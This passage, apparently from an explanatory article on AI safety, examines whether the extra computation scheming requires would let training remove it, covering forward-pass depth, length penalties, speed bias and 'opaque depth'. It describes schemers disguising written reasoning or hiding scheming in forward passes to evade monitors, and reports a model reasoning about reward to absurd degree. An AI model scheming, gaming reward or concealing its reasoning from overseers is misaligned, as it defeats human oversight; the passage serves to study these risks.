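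Longer plans may still not fit in one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary programs solve in a reasonable time, including a general form of planning under uncertainty. A model limited to one forward pass should therefore struggle to plan an elaborate takeover, even if it can easily decide to keep behaving well.

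### Models that can reason at length

Written reasoning removes most of this limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model can use a conclusion from the last layer of one pass in the first layer of the next. With 10,000 serial steps per pass, a model that writes 10,000 tokens has up to 100 million steps. Ten steps of unwritten reasoning, done once, would use 0.00001% of them.

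If the schemer writes its reasoning down, it might use 50 of the 10,000 tokens, or 0.5%. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and developers subtract 0.00001 for each token. The schemer then loses 0.0005 of reward per task, which it could make up by solving one more problem in every 2,000. Such a small loss might eventually affect training, but many other differences between models would matter more.

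*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that the extra computation scheming requires doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an openly available reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that if such a model began training with a short passage of scheming in its reasoning, a similar amount of reinforcement learning would not remove the scheming, even with a mild length penalty. This is a forecast about a possible experiment, so it isn't evidence that scheming survives training.

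The post gives other reasons to worry less about scheming. Reasoning models learn most of what they know from human text, which rarely shows a helpful assistant secretly scheming while working hard on math problems. The same weights also produce short and long reasoning. If a model has little room to scheme in short answers and learns a benign way of thinking there, it may carry that over to long ones. Speed could then matter indirectly, even when the model has plenty of time. For the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, the post's author now puts the chance of scheming at about 15%, down from about 25%.

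A reply to the post describes a version of an OpenAI model that reasoned about how to get reward "to a truly absurd degree", and did so more as reinforcement learning went on. The post's author answers that these examples came from tests designed to encourage rule-breaking. The examples still suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically remove long reasoning about the training process. But such reasoning can increase the model's reward, whereas a schemer's thoughts about its long-term goal bring no extra reward.

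Penalising length on each task would create what Hubinger calls an average-case speed bias. This would give a model a reason not to scheme on easy tasks, where a short answer is enough. But Hubinger thinks deception might still be the easiest approach on hard tasks, which need a lot of reasoning anyway. The penalty would then have the least effect on the tasks where a capable schemer could do the most harm.

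For models that can reason at length on every task, the extra computation that scheming takes is therefore a weak reason to expect training to prevent it. But people and other AI systems can read written reasoning, so a schemer has to disguise what it writes or fit its scheming into the forward passes between written tokens to avoid detection. Low opaque depth limits how much scheming can fit there, but doesn't guarantee that the writing is understandable. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning out of their measure, even if it makes written reasoning illegible.

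New designs could remove the limit on unwritten reasoning as well. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many words at once and revises them over up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at no more than 23,571 if people can understand the intermediate drafts, close to the 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. If they can't, the bound rises to 608,016. For a model with a persistent memory that people can't read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the opaque depth unbounded, because any amount of earlier reasoning could have shaped the memory's contents.
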